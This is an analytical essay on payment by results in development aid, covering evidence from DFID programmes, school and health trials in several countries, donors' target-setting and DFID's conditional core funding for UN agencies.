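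DFID paid no bonus for the additional results. People in the extra villages that suppliers had covered as insurance still benefited, but the suppliers had to recover the cost elsewhere. They learned to allow for inflation, unreliable partners and contingencies in their prices. A donor may therefore pay for risk through a higher price even when the contract appears to pass that risk to the supplier.

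Two suppliers also protected their cash flow by agreeing to be paid for activities as well as results. e-Pact found that these activities took a lot of time to document and check, and that DFID could have reimbursed them in the ordinary way without weakening the incentive. At an event in March 2016, the suppliers told DFID that any future programme should include early payment during a start-up phase.

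The invitation to tender did not make clear which results would count or how anyone would verify them, which discouraged several organizations from bidding. Some private companies regarded the programme as very high risk. After signing, DFID took back part of the risk by in effect accepting some of the financial loss on two occasions when major events disrupted the Oxfam consortium's work. The contract had no rule for sharing such losses, so the two sides spent time negotiating. Sharing the losses was probably fairer than leaving the consortium to bear them all, but a rule agreed in advance would have let bidders account for the risk in their prices.

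e-Pact concluded that payment by results could work for water and sanitation, but that making all of the money conditional was neither necessary nor the best choice. The evidence is limited, because this was a high-profile programme that got unusual attention from senior managers, and there was no similar programme with ordinary grants for comparison. The suppliers also cared about their reputations and worked on things that earned them no payment. Their success does not establish that a smaller charity could survive the same terms.

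### Whether freedom led to innovation

The tariff partly determines whether a recipient that is free to choose its methods will experiment. Suppose a donor pays £1 million for meeting a target and nothing extra for exceeding it. A tested method has a 90% chance of meeting the target, while a new method has a 50% chance of tripling the result and otherwise achieves nothing. The tested method would earn the recipient £900,000 on average and the new one £500,000, so even a risk-neutral organization would choose the tested method.

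If the donor pays for every unit of the result without a limit, the new method is worth £1.5 million on average, and a risk-neutral organization would switch to it. But a charity with £500,000 in reserve that follows the rule about doubling its funds would value the tested method at about £840,000 and the new one at £820,000, so it would slightly prefer the tested method. Scientists face a related problem when funders do not tolerate early failure.

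The WASH Results suppliers followed this logic. DFID let them propose their own indicators and design their own programmes, yet they overwhelmingly relied on proven methods. SNV, for example, used an approach it had run in Asia since 2009. e-Pact found several cases of suppliers adapting as they went but no method new to the sector. The suppliers' choice was reasonable if the old methods worked, but a donor that wanted new methods would need different terms.

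Only those at the top of each consortium had this freedom, too. Senior managers supervised their field teams tightly because the organization's income depended on those teams, and local partners generally worked under ordinary grants that required them to report their spending and activities. Those grants protected small partners from financial risk but left the people closest to the villages with little more say over their methods than under ordinary aid.

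The pattern extends beyond these two programmes. *What works for Payment by Results Mechanisms in DFID Programmes*, Clist's 2017 review of 20 programmes, found little evidence that payment by results had increased innovation or autonomy. The finding was provisional because many of the programmes were still running and had no robust evaluation.

Health workers can work harder under payment by results without improving their methods or earning more. In Huillery and Seban's trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, workers whose facilities were paid by results worked harder but did not change their methods. Clist reports that the facilities earned 42% less and that workers' take-home pay fell by 34% on average, and attributes this to design problems and poor decisions. For example, if a clinic gives up a fixed grant of $1,000 a month for $5 per patient, and its staff raise the number of patients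 from 100 to 120 a month, it still earns only $600 a month.

A review of schemes under the World Bank's Health Results Innovation Trust Fund, cited by Clist, found that clinics in Argentina, Afghanistan, Cameroon, Zambia and Zimbabwe did gain more control over their own affairs. Clinics that had previously followed orders from a ministry may have had more to gain from such a scheme than international charities, which already designed their own projects.

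But the people who run a clinic do not control everything that affects its results. In Afghanistan, the payments motivated health workers, but the scheme's designers had given too little thought to whether patients would come. In Zimbabwe, staff in areas with payment by results were more likely to report burnout.

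## Neglect of work that is not measured

A recipient that can bear the financial risk of a results contract still has to divide its staff's time between work the contract pays for and work it does not. The multitask model predicts that the recipient will do too little of the second kind. Trials in schools, clinics and villages have found this in some places but not in others, partly because some unrewarded tasks compete with the rewarded ones and others benefit from them.

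### How paid work displaces unpaid work

Suppose a charity's team has 12 months to divide between teaching mothers about nutrition and weighing their children, and values the two tasks equally. If it spends t₁ months on teaching and t₂ months on weighing, the value it places on its work is

ln t₁ + ln t₂

The logarithm means that each doubling of the time spent on a task is worth the same, so the first month matters much more than the tenth. The team does best with six months on each. Now a donor offers to pay for weighing, and the payment adds a weight of *b* to that task:

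ln t₁ + (1 + b) ln t₂

An extra month of teaching is worth 1/t₁ to the team, and an extra month of weighing is worth (1 + b)/t₂. The team moves time from one to the other until these values are equal, which leaves 12/(2 + b) months for teaching.

| Incentive strength *b* | Months of teaching (unpaid) | Months of weighing (paid) | Equally divided months of the same value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12.0 |
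| 1 | 4 | 8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 10.4 |

The last column values the work as the team did before the offer. By that standard, four months of teaching and eight of weighing are worth as much as 11.3 months divided equally between the two, so the payment has wasted less than a month. At b = 2 it has wasted 1.6 months. The team still cares about teaching as much as before, but a donor that looks only at weighing will see the time spent on it rise by half.

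The loss is smaller if the tasks help each other. A health worker who weighs a child can answer the mother's questions on the same visit. Suppose the result of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the square root of the time spent on the other. At b = 2 the team keeps five months for teaching, and the result of the teaching falls by only 10%. If each result depended equally on the time spent on both tasks, the payment would not change how the team divides its time.

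Unpaid work also falls less when the team has spare time. If the team had 18 months, spent six of them idle and valued idleness as much as either task, a payment with b = 1 would add three months of weighing. Half of that time would come from idleness and half from teaching, so teaching would fall to 4.5 months, compared with 4 if the team had no spare time.

### Anaemia and mathematics in China

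Feeding schoolchildren and teaching them compete for staff time, but children who get enough iron also learn more easily. *Do you get what you pay for with school-based health programs?* (Sylvia, Luo and colleagues, 2013) tested which effect was stronger in 57 primary schools in poor counties of north-west China. The researchers gave 15 principals information about anaemia and a subsidy of 1.5 yuan ($0.22) per pupil per day, enough for two or three ounces of red meat. They gave another 15 the same, and also promised them 150 yuan ($23) for each one-child drop in the number with anaemia. A typical principal earned about 2,500 yuan a month, so 17 fewer anaemic children would bring in an extra month's salary. The remaining 27 schools got nothing.

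In the schools with payment, pupils who were healthy at the start scored 0.20 standard deviations lower in mathematics than similar pupils in the schools that got nothing. For the healthiest pupils the difference was 0.27, which would move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 39th percentile. These children had little to gain from more iron, so any loss of teaching would be clearest in their scores.

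Whether the payment itself caused the loss is less certain. When Sylvia and colleagues compared the schools with payment to those with only the subsidy, the difference was not statistically significant for healthy pupils and was borderline significant for the healthiest. The average score across all pupils fell by 0.16 standard deviations in the first semester but had recovered by the second. Sylvia and colleagues also cite a meal programme in Kenyan preschools that displaced 15% of teaching time even though the schools had hired a cook, so a subsidy alone can have this effect.

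Another reason for concern is that anaemic pupils' mathematics scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations in the subsidy schools but by only 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, in the schools with payment. Their haemoglobin levels rose by about the same amount in both groups. The payments may still have had some effect on the measured outcome, since J-PAL's *Effectiveness of Provider Incentives for Anemia Reduction in Rural China*, a summary by a research centre that runs such trials, reports that anaemia fell significantly only in the schools with payment.

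When one task depends on another, a donor might do better to pay for the dependent one. Rewarding a school principal for exam scores also gives them a reason to feed the children, because hungry children learn less, whereas rewarding them for reducing anaemia gives them no additional reason to teach. Sylvia's doctoral dissertation, *Managerial Incentives in Public Service Delivery*, suggests combining stronger rewards for academic results with information about how nutrition affects them. It also reports that paying principals to reduce anaemia moved resources away from education but did not significantly lower exam scores after one year, so some neglect of education may do little harm to scores.

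### Exam results in Kenya and India

When a donor pays for exam results, any work the exam doesn't measure goes unpaid. In Kenya, a charity offered prizes to teachers of grades 4 to 8 in 50 schools, chosen at random from 100, based on how the whole school performed in the annual district exams (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya*). *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) found that scores rose on those exams but not on others. Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework. But schools became more likely to hold exam preparation sessions, by 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 in the second, according to J-PAL. An earlier version of Glewwe and colleagues' study reported that the pupils lost their lead after the programme ended.

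To stop schools from getting rid of weak pupils, the charity gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exam. Schools then got more of their enrolled pupils to take the exam, which they could do on exam day, but the dropout rate did not change.

An Indian trial had much better results. In *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman studied 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh. Teachers in 200 of them could earn bonuses if their pupils improved in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in these schools were ahead of pupils in the other 100 by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They were also ahead by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in science and social studies, which did not count towards the bonuses.

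Reading and arithmetic are useful in other subjects, so in this case teaching the rewarded subjects probably helped pupils in the rest. Teachers also reported holding extra classes outside school hours, which don't take time from regular lessons. The tests included questions that required pupils to understand the material, and these questions are harder to rehearse for than a familiar exam.

The gains in this trial were larger after two years than after one, although Clist lists it among those in which incentives worked in the short run but not the long run. Muralidharan later followed the schools for five years and found that pupils whose teachers earned individual bonuses were further ahead, including in the unpaid subjects. Bonuses shared by a whole school had much weaker effects, and the Kenyan prizes were of this kind. The Indian trial is good evidence that paying for results in two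 subjects need not harm the others, but it is weaker evidence about work that no written test covers, such as settling quarrels or noticing that a child is ill.

### Health services in Indonesia and Zimbabwe

The largest of these trials took place in about 3,000 Indonesian villages. Olken, Onishi and Wong (2014), in *Should Aid Reward Performance?*, studied Generasi, a government programme that gave each village about $10,000 a year to spend on mothers' and children's health and on schooling. In some subdistricts, chosen by lottery, a fifth of the following year's money depended on how a village did against its neighbours on 12 indicators, from prenatal visits to school attendance. Villages in other subdistricts got the same grants, advice and annual scores, but the scores did not affect their money. A third group got no grants. Any difference in results between the first two groups must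 therefore come from linking money to scores or from chance.

After 18 months, the eight health indicators were on average 0.04 standard deviations better in the villages with payment. Pregnant women made about 0.6 more prenatal visits and midwives worked 12% longer hours. The four education indicators did not differ. By 30 months the lead in health was too small to detect, because the other villages had caught up. The programme was still running then, and the villages with payment had mostly kept their gains, although Clist writes in a 2016 article that the gains had vanished after the programme ended. The payments seem to have sped up improvement without increasing it in the end.

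Olken and colleagues looked for neglect in many areas, including family planning, the treatment of illness, the content of midwives' consultations and children's work outside school. They found no sign that payment had made any of these worse. One possible reason is that much of the work of a midwife's visit is getting to the village. Once there, she can see another patient with little extra effort, whether or not the visit earns points. The 12 indicators also covered a large share of what the villages were supposed to do, which left less to neglect. The government set the points for each indicator roughly in proportion to its difficulty. A birth with a trained attendant earned 100 points, for example, and weighing a child earned two.

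Deaths among newborn babies may be an important exception. At 30 months, the share of recently born babies who had died before their first birthday was 1.6 percentage points higher in the villages with payment than in those with ordinary grants. Nearly all of this difference came from deaths in the first month of life, mostly on the first day. Midwives may have done more prenatal visits but done them less well, although the aspects of quality that the survey covered had not declined. Or better care may have allowed some fragile pregnancies to end in a live birth instead of a miscarriage, which would be an improvement in health despite the additional deaths. More babies were born early in the villages with payment, which fits the second explanation, but Olken and colleagues could not rule out the first.

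Clist reports that evaluators of a health scheme in Zimbabwe examined several services that the scheme did not pay for, and found no decline in the number of cases clinics treated in any of them. Clist regards this as particularly strong evidence because the evaluators had good data on those services. But the services that the scheme did pay for had not improved much. A clinic that barely responds to a payment has no need to take time from other work, so the scheme is a weak test of whether a more effective incentive would lead clinics to neglect other services.

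Dijkstra cites a review of 12 health programmes in which studies of Rwanda and Tanzania found less attention to preventive care and quality, and possibly to other necessary care that earned no reward. Most of the quantitative studies in Dijkstra's review did not measure results that earned no payment, so it is hard to say how common neglect is. The absence of reports from most programmes is only weak evidence that neglect is rare there.

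### Cherry-picking

Recipients can neglect people as well as tasks. Suppose a donor pays a training company £200 for each trainee who finds work. Training a young man from the capital costs £100 and leads to a job 80% of the time, so the company makes £60 on average. Training a widow from a remote village costs £150 and leads to a job half the time, so the company loses £50 on average. The company will fill its classes with young men from the capital, even if a job would make more difference to the widow.

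The donor can correct this by paying more for the harder case. If the donor paid £420 for each widow who finds work, the company would again make £60 on average and would have no financial reason to prefer either trainee. Nepal's Employment Fund similarly paid providers higher rates for disadvantaged groups, with payment depending on whether trainees were in work three and six months later. Evaluators found no obvious cherry-picking. The programme raised employment considerably and helped women more than men.

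This remedy depends on information that a donor may not have. To set the £420, the donor had to know the cost of the training and the chance of a job. If the donor sets the rate too high, the company will neglect the young men instead. A higher rate for widows also doesn't stop the company from choosing the widows with the most schooling. The donor could divide trainees into finer groups, but each new group makes the tariff harder to understand and gives the company another category to dispute.

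Even so, some protection seems much better than none. Dijkstra found that schemes with explicit rules to reach poor and vulnerable people often reached them, while schemes without such rules often made services less equal through cherry-picking. This finding fits what the Girls' Education Challenge reported about girls who were easier to reach.

Another protection is to withhold the names of the people whose improvement would earn a payment. The Chinese principals knew what percentage of their pupils were anaemic but not which ones. A principal with the names could have given meat only to the children just below the threshold and ignored both the severely anaemic and the healthy. In Indonesia, the government instead divided each bonus pool among villages in the same subdistrict, so that rich districts could not take the money meant for poor ones.

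### Whether payment weakens motivation

In the time-allocation example, the team always spends some time on teaching because it still values it. The incentive does much more damage if it also reduces the value the team places on teaching. If the payment halved that value, b = 1 would leave 2.4 months for teaching instead of 4. Clist describes a similar idea in Neal's work on teachers, who have norms about how much time each part of the job deserves and find it harder to depart from them the further they go. Strong norms of this kind limit the distortion.

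The Israeli day-care study suggests that payment can weaken a norm for some time. Gneezy and Rustichini found that parents kept arriving late after the centres dropped the fine. A donor that introduces a tariff and then withdraws it may not restore the original behaviour.

Control may have a similar effect even without payment. In a laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, which Clist describes, one participant could set a minimum performance for another. People did less when they faced a minimum than when they could choose freely, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. Payment by results often involves a target and frequent checks, so it could provoke the same reaction. But the experiment was a short encounter between individuals, while a charity deals with a donor for years and may see an audit as routine.

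Bonuses can also distract workers. In Burundi, health workers came to expect a bonus whatever their performance, and reportedly spent time in long discussions about getting it instead of treating people.

Other health workers seem to have found the payments encouraging. Evaluators in Zambia found large gains in satisfaction and motivation. One worker said that colleagues who used to come late now arrived on time and carried out full procedures instead of taking shortcuts. According to an account that Clist cites, the recognition mattered more than the money, because these workers had felt undervalued. In Ethiopia, where some regions passed DFID's payments on to schools, officials also described the reward as motivating.

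If recognition explains the improvement, donors could provide recognition more cheaply than performance payments. The Indonesian villages without performance payments also received annual scores and discussed them with their neighbours, and they caught up with the paid villages within 30 months. The trial did not include villages with grants but no scores, so it cannot show how much the scores contributed.

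Payment by results may also change who does the work. Under another scheme in Burundi, qualified nurses heard that they could earn more in provinces with payment by results and moved there. Measures of some paid services were about 20 percentage points higher in those provinces than in the comparison provinces. If the nurses came from the comparison provinces, part of that gap reflects a loss there as well as an improvement in the provinces with payment by results. The nurses who respond most to money may also care less about the unpaid parts of the job. Clist cites an Indonesian experiment in which higher pay attracted people who cared less about an organization's aims, though this does not show that the Burundian nurses were like them.

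### Natsios's claim about measurable aid

Andrew Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development from 2001 to 2006, argued more broadly in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010) that the more transformative an aid programme is, the harder it is to measure. A donor can count the pills it has supplied, but it is much harder to measure an improvement in a health ministry's ability to run clinics after the donor leaves. Natsios thought that pressure from auditors, budget officials and Congress was pushing American aid towards work that is easy to measure.

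None of the trials tests this claim directly, because they compare paid and unpaid versions of the same programme, while Natsios compared different kinds of programme. They also examined only unpaid work that researchers could measure. Surveyors can ask whether a midwife discussed nutrition or test whether a child has learned science, but they are much less likely to notice that an official has stopped training a successor or that a clinic has stopped asking patients what they need.

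The claim is also difficult to refute. If researchers found a good measure of a ministry's competence and showed that a programme had improved it, that programme would no longer count as hard to measure. The strong version also has clear exceptions, such as vaccination, which is among the easiest kinds of aid to count and eradicated smallpox. The more defensible version is that countable work has an advantage in competing for money, regardless of its value. The Chinese and Kenyan trials support a small part of this, because staff did more of what earned a reward while other learning fell or failed to improve.

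Long follow-ups by people who do not set the payments are a better test, but they are rare. The World Bank's *Long-Term Impact Evaluation of Generasi* (2018) returned to the Indonesian villages nine years after the programme began. The government had extended the performance payments to all programme areas in 2010, so the evaluation is better evidence about Generasi as a whole than about the payments. The earlier effects on malnutrition and school enrolment were no longer visible, partly because villages outside the programme had also improved. But young children in programme villages were still weighed 6% more often, and the share of parents attending parenting classes was 8.5 percentage points higher. The World Bank considers the revival of the monthly village health posts one of the programme's greatest achievements. Natsios thought measurable aid tended to neglect this sort of institutional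 change. However, the villages were still receiving the grants, and attendance appears to have dropped when the money for food at the posts was interrupted in 2015.

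## How donors choose targets and whether they withhold money

A results contract gives the recipient a reason to perform only if the recipient expects the donor to withhold money when results fall short. Donors often find it hard to do so. An aid official has a budget to spend by the end of the financial year, and a large underspend looks like bad planning. From 2015, British law also set a target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid each year, so when one programme spent too little, another had to spend more. Missing a results target embarrasses both the official who designed the programme and the ministry that missed it, and the two usually have to work together again.

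### Why donors seldom withhold money

In a 2003 article on older conditional aid, the economist Jakob Svensson found that donors tended to pay out what they had promised regardless of how the recipient government performed. He blamed the way donors allocate aid. Once a donor has set aside £50 million for one country, the official in charge has no other use for it, so refusing to pay hurts the recipient and gains the official nothing. Svensson proposed that donors set aside a single sum for a group of countries and divide it according to performance, so that paying a weak performer would leave less for a stronger one. Indonesia's government did something similar when it made neighbouring villages compete for the same bonus pool.

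Money that a donor does withhold can also come back through another grant. DFID offered Rwanda £50 for each additional pupil who sat certain exams. If a ministry thinks there is an even chance that the donor will pay despite a shortfall, and that half of any money withheld will return as other aid, an additional pupil is worth only £12.50 to it. In general, the incentive strength *b* falls to

q(1 − r)b

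where *q* is the chance that the donor withholds the money and *r* is the share that returns.

DFID withheld money in Rwanda, where it paid £5.44 million of a possible £9 million. How much the country lost depends on what happened to the other £3.56 million, which a tariff alone does not determine. Rwanda lost the money if it went to another country, but lost little if DFID's local office could spend it on other Rwandan projects, although the finance ministry would then have had less freedom over how to use it.

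A formula determined the payment in Rwanda, as it did when Gavi paid Laos nothing for 2017. Withholding money is probably harder when an official has to judge whether a government has done enough. Dijkstra concludes that donors, especially bilateral ones, find it harder to withhold money from governments than from service providers. Bilateral donors are themselves governments and may want the recipient's help with trade or security.

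### Three trade-offs in choosing a target

A donor that expects trouble over withholding money can avoid it by choosing a target the recipient is almost sure to meet. Dijkstra describes three trade-offs that affect this choice.

One trade-off is between rewarding results that the recipient can control and rewarding more ambitious ones. This is the choice between outputs and outcomes that Clist described. A clinic can arrange more antenatal visits, for example, but a payment per visit gives it no reason to look for new ways to prevent deaths in childbirth. Dijkstra thinks this problem is probably worse in education than in health, where the link between early and final results is better understood.

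Donors also have to choose between predictable payment and a real incentive. The table gives invented probabilities for three conditions that a donor might attach to a £3 million payment for maternal health.

| Condition | Chance of success with the payment | Chance without it | Average amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry publishes a midwifery plan | 98% | 95% | £2.94m |
| 1,000 more midwives complete their training | 90% | 60% | £2.70m |
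| Deaths in childbirth fall by 10% | 50% | 40% | £1.50m |

An official who wants to spend the budget will prefer the plan, although the payment makes it only three percentage points more likely. Paying for trained midwives has the largest effect in this example. Paying for the condition closest to the goal has a smaller effect, and half the time it leaves the donor with £3 million to spend elsewhere.

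A larger payment increases the reward for gaming and for neglecting other work, as the multitask model predicts. Dijkstra expects this problem to be most serious when the recipient has several complex tasks whose results are hard to measure, as in health and education. A donor can reduce the problem by putting less money at stake, but then the recipient has less reason to improve.

For these reasons, donors lean towards targets for processes and simple outputs. According to Dijkstra, donors tend to safeguard their payments by picking indicators that are easy to reach, which do little to stimulate performance. The World Bank's disbursement-linked indicators allow this, since the Bank attaches a sum to each indicator and releases it when the government meets that indicator, which can be a health outcome but can also be a new policy or a published audit. The European Union faces the same choice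 with the "variable tranches" of its budget support, which depend on results.

A process target can still be worth paying for if the process is the real obstacle. A government might have the money and staff to train midwives but be unable to start until it changes its licensing rules. To choose that target, the donor has to know that the rules are the obstacle, and payment by results was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

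Dijkstra argues that the pressure for predictable payment is strongest when a donor and a low-income government depend on each other, weaker when the recipient is a charity, and absent when it is a company. Payment by results therefore seems most promising to her when companies supply poor people with things like energy or water, where results come quickly and are fairly easy to measure.

### Paying whole UN agencies on results

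DFID's core funding for UN agencies is the closest precedent in aid for paying whole organizations on results. Core funding goes into an organization's central budget, and the organization decides how to spend it. In 2017, DFID made 30% of this money conditional on the agencies jointly making progress on reforms, according to *The UK's approach to funding the UN humanitarian system*, a December 2018 review by Britain's aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI). FCDO's *Humanitarian Reform of the United Nations through Core Funding (2017-2020)* lists seven recipients, including the World Food Programme (WFP), the children's fund UNICEF and the refugee agency UNHCR. DFID also attached conditions to its core funding for UN development agencies and the Red Cross.

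The amounts at stake were modest. DFID (2017) promised WFP £160 million over four years, with 30% conditional from the second year, so WFP could lose £12 million a year if DFID paid in equal instalments. In 2017–18 DFID gave UN humanitarian agencies £191 million in core funding and £656 million for specific emergencies, according to the International Development Sub-Committee's *ICAI’s review of the UK’s approach to funding the UN humanitarian system* (2019), the record of a parliamentary hearing. Thirty per cent of the core funding would be £57 million, or about 7% of the two sums combined. Britain supplied 10% to 15% of the humanitarian system's funding, so the conditional part was at most about 1% of the system's income.

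DFID negotiated the targets with the agencies, drawing on promises they had made at the 2016 World Humanitarian Summit and in the Grand Bargain, an agreement between donors and aid organizations on reforms. The targets covered areas such as giving people cash instead of goods, assessing needs jointly and listening to aid recipients. UN officials complained that DFID had picked the promises it liked from a bargain that also placed obligations on donors. They also pointed out that nobody had yet agreed how to carry out many of the promises or measure progress on them.

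Paying for reforms made the scheme resemble the conditional aid that payment by results was meant to replace. ICAI warned that the agencies might only appear to comply. For example, some people told ICAI that aid programmes might set up complaints procedures without becoming meaningfully more accountable. ICAI noted that DFID had stopped using aid to buy policy reforms from governments because of this risk.

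#### Joint responsibility

All the agencies stood to lose money if the group missed its target. DFID wanted them to cooperate more and compete less, and most funding gives an agency no reason to help its rivals. But a joint target weakens each agency's incentive. If seven agencies each have £10 million at stake, and one of them could ensure the target was met by spending £15 million, the group would be £55 million better off but that agency would lose £5 million, so it will spend the money only if the others share the cost.

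Joint responsibility also adds risk. If success requires all seven agencies to do their part, and each has an independent 90% chance of doing so, the chance of success is 48%. OCHA, the UN's coordinating office, could lose money because of decisions at UNICEF or WFP that it has little power to influence. Matthew Wyatt, the DFID official responsible for humanitarian work, acknowledged this problem at the hearing but said each exemption would weaken the incentive to cooperate.

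DFID made one exemption from the scheme, for the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF), which collects money from donors and passes it to agencies when a crisis breaks out. CERF does not run aid operations itself. DFID had spent years building it up, and withholding money would have damaged that work and left less for people in the next emergency, so the threat was hardly believable. ICAI's *The UK’s approach to funding the UN humanitarian system* (2020), a follow-up to the first review, reports the exemption and DFID's plan to fund CERF separately.

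#### Whether DFID withheld anything

DFID released the first conditional payment in full. Wyatt told the MPs in March 2019 that the agencies had met all the agreed results. But ICAI had reported three months earlier that DFID had not yet set baselines or arranged independent checks. DFID hired its monitors only at the end of January 2019. Their first round of checks, which assessed the agencies against 30 indicators, took place in 2019, later than planned. The first payment therefore probably relied mainly on the agencies' own reports. If so, it fails Clist and Verschoor's test that a donor should pay only on verified results.

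Full payment could mean that the agencies worked hard or that the targets were easy. Wyatt's evidence makes the second explanation plausible. He argued that the scheme should not make funding uncertain, because the agencies had accepted the targets as reasonable and could meet them together. He said they should plan on receiving all the money. Paul Harvey, who led ICAI's review, replied that "you cannot have it both ways", because DFID has a meaningful threat only if the agencies might lose the money, and that possibility makes their income uncertain.

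Harvey's point is right, and uncertain funding costs money. Wyatt himself cited a study in which WFP saved 18% to 30% on supplies because predictable funding let it buy early. If WFP had waited for its conditional £12 million before buying food, it could have lost savings of roughly £2 million to £4 million a year. A credible threat to withhold money would be worthwhile only if it improved the agencies' work by more than this.

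#### What changed inside the agencies

The clearest change was that OCHA's instructions for 2019 on how country offices should assess humanitarian needs now covered DFID's requirements. Wyatt also said that some agency staff had found the scheme useful for getting reforms onto their senior managers' agenda. UNICEF officials told ICAI something similar about DFID's emphasis on accountability to people in crises. These are plausible early effects, but they are changes in documents and managers' attention, which a large donor might have achieved through an explicit request without a financial penalty.

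Wyatt reported progress on joint needs assessments, accountability and the use of cash, though he was careful not to credit the payments with it. The use of cash was already growing before DFID made any core funding conditional, with the amount of humanitarian aid given as cash and vouchers doubling between 2014 and 2016. ICAI attributed DFID's part in this growth to a clear position, good evidence and money for cash programmes in individual countries.

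Neither of ICAI's reports documents gaming, but in its 2018 review ICAI saw a danger that the agencies were reacting defensively, by managing their financial risk instead of reforming more vigorously. ICAI thought better design might fix the scheme's faults. In 2020 it rated DFID's response adequate, noting that independent checks seemed to have made the agencies' reports more rigorous.

#### The evaluation that DFID commissioned

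DFID had commissioned a study that might have settled some of these questions. *Evaluation, Learning, and Verification for Agency Reform (ELVAR)* (2019), by Itad, the consultancy that led the work, describes the plan. The evaluators would ask whether the agencies had improved on the reforms DFID wanted, how much of the improvement the payments had caused, and what unintended consequences and extra costs had followed. Another consultancy, Oxford Policy Management, helped with verification.

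The verifiers were also to help agencies strengthen their data systems and advise DFID on better targets. This suits a scheme meant to improve organizations, but it makes the verifiers less independent than auditors who only confirm a count. A verifier who has spent a year improving an agency's reporting may find it awkward to conclude that the agency should lose its money.

The evaluation seems to have ended early. In January 2019, DFID awarded Oxford Policy Management a contract of up to £3.2 million, running to January 2022, to monitor and evaluate payment by results in core funding to UN and Red Cross agencies (DFID, 2019). This was almost certainly the ELVAR contract. According to the public notice from DFID (2019), updated in May 2021, the government terminated the contract in April 2021 because of cuts to the aid budget. Itad does not appear to have published any findings, although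 DFID's 2014 strategy had promised independent evaluations. It is therefore unclear whether DFID withheld money in later rounds, or whether the payments affected the agencies in ways that ordinary core funding would not have.

*Improving Performance in the Multilateral Humanitarian System* (Saez, Sida and colleagues, 2021) found that Britain was still the only donor attaching measurable financial consequences to predetermined targets. DFID had written in its plan that its core funding was too small a share of agency budgets to give it much influence without other donors, but it went ahead alone. The United States supplied 43% of donor contributions to WFP in 2020, so WFP had much more reason to worry about American priorities than about a British penalty.

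Saez and colleagues recommend that donors give agencies more core funding and judge their central functions through joint assessments. Independent measurement of outcomes would inform pooled funds for particular crises. This would put financial pressure closer to work with measurable results and spare agencies from having to meet a different set of targets for every donor.

DFID reported better results from its funding of international agricultural research centres. An evaluation published by DFID (2016) found that agreeing key deliverables at the start and reviewing performance every year gave the centres a clear focus and helped them produce high-quality research. This is evidence for agreed goals and regular reviews, but it does not show how much the threat of losing money contributed.

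### Short contracts and quick fixes

A short contract favours work that produces results before the contract ends. For example, a donor might pay a ministry £50 a year for each additional child who can read. The ministry could run reading camps that help 1,000 more children every year, starting at once. Or it could reform its teacher-training colleges, which would help nobody for three years and then 5,000 more children every year. Under a three-year contract, the camps would earn £150,000 and the reform nothing. Under a five-year contract, the camps would earn £250,000 and the reform £500,000.

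But a longer contract helps only if the ministry believes it will last. If the ministry sees a one in three chance each year after the first that the donor will end the scheme, the camps are worth about £130,000 on average over five years and the reform about £123,000, so the ministry would again slightly prefer the camps. Aid budgets are vulnerable to new ministers and spending cuts. The evaluation of the UN payments, for example, ended early.

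Delays can also reduce the useful time in a contract. DFID's core funding ran for four years, but DFID was slow to hire monitors, which left the agencies less time to learn from the checks. ICAI thought this made the agencies less likely to experiment.

The Global Fund, which finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, makes part of its funding decision midway through a grant. According to Dijkstra, good performance in the first two years earns further money for years three to five. This limits the fund's losses on a failing programme and supports a successful one for longer. However, a recipient still has to show results within two years, so the teacher-training reform would fail this test unless the donor also accepted early signs of progress, such as a new curriculum, which would again be process targets.

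### Controls that remain

Donors could compensate recipients for these pressures by leaving them free to choose their methods, as supporters of payment by results promised. DFID's agreements with the UN agencies did not do this in practice. DFID made core funding conditional on results while also demanding more reports and more checks on how agencies managed the money. UN officials and some of DFID's own specialists told ICAI that the department had become too demanding a donor. In Iraq, DFID did not join a trial of a common reporting format for donors, because its staff were busy with the emergency in Mosul.

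DFID had good reasons to want some of this information. Revelations in 2018 that aid workers had sexually exploited people in Haiti led to new demands for safeguards throughout the aid system. Donors remain answerable to the public for fraud and abuse even when they pay only for results, so they cannot easily stop supervising how the work is done. Wyatt pointed out that ICAI itself wanted DFID both to simplify its reporting and to find out more about the agencies' subcontractors.

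Still, every check takes staff time, and agencies pass many of the requirements on to smaller organizations. Harvey told the MPs that the UN gives charities very short contracts that don't cover many of their costs, even when the UN agency has several years of funding. A local charity at the end of this chain may therefore have neither the freedom that payment by results is supposed to bring nor the security of a core grant. By 2020, UN agencies said they had noticed no significant reduction in DFID's requirements, and ICAI found that DFID was still not centrally tracking their cost.

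## Whether payment by results improves outcomes overall

A results scheme usually brings a clinic or school more money and a new way of earning it, and either could improve its work. Suppose half the mothers in a district give birth in a clinic. A donor pays some clinics an average of $10,000 a year for results, and the share in their area rises to 60%. It gives other clinics $10,000 a year without conditions, and the share there rises to 58%. An evaluator who compared the clinics paid by results with clinics that got nothing would credit the scheme with a gain of ten percentage points, although eight of those came from the extra money and only two from tying it to results.

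Most evaluations compare payment by results with no scheme at all. That comparison is enough for a health ministry deciding whether to accept a donor's offer. But a donor that has already decided to spend the money needs to know whether to make payment conditional on results, and far fewer studies can help with that.

### Nepal, Pakistan and northern Uganda

Nepal's Employment Fund, which paid training providers according to whether their trainees found work, has one of the best results of any DFID programme. Chakravarty, Lundberg and colleagues, in *The role of training programs for youth employment in Nepal*, found that the fund raised non-farm employment by 15 to 16 percentage points, according to Clist. Average monthly income rose by 921 rupees (about $12), or 72%. But the study compared trainees with young people who got no training from the fund, so it doesn't rule out that the providers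 would have done just as well with the same money in advance.

*Vocational Training Programs and Youth Labor Market Outcomes*, a later paper by the same researchers, gives a more cautious estimate. The fund gave places to applicants who scored above a threshold, so the researchers compared people on either side of it. Qualifying for a place raised non-farm employment by about 10 points, and the effect was up to 31 points for people who took the training because they qualified. Most of the gain came from women who started businesses at home. The researchers also found signs that someone had manipulated the scores, and had to reconstruct them from the application forms. Providers may have been cherry-picking, since they had a financial reason to prefer applicants who would easily find work, but favours to friends would leave the same signs.

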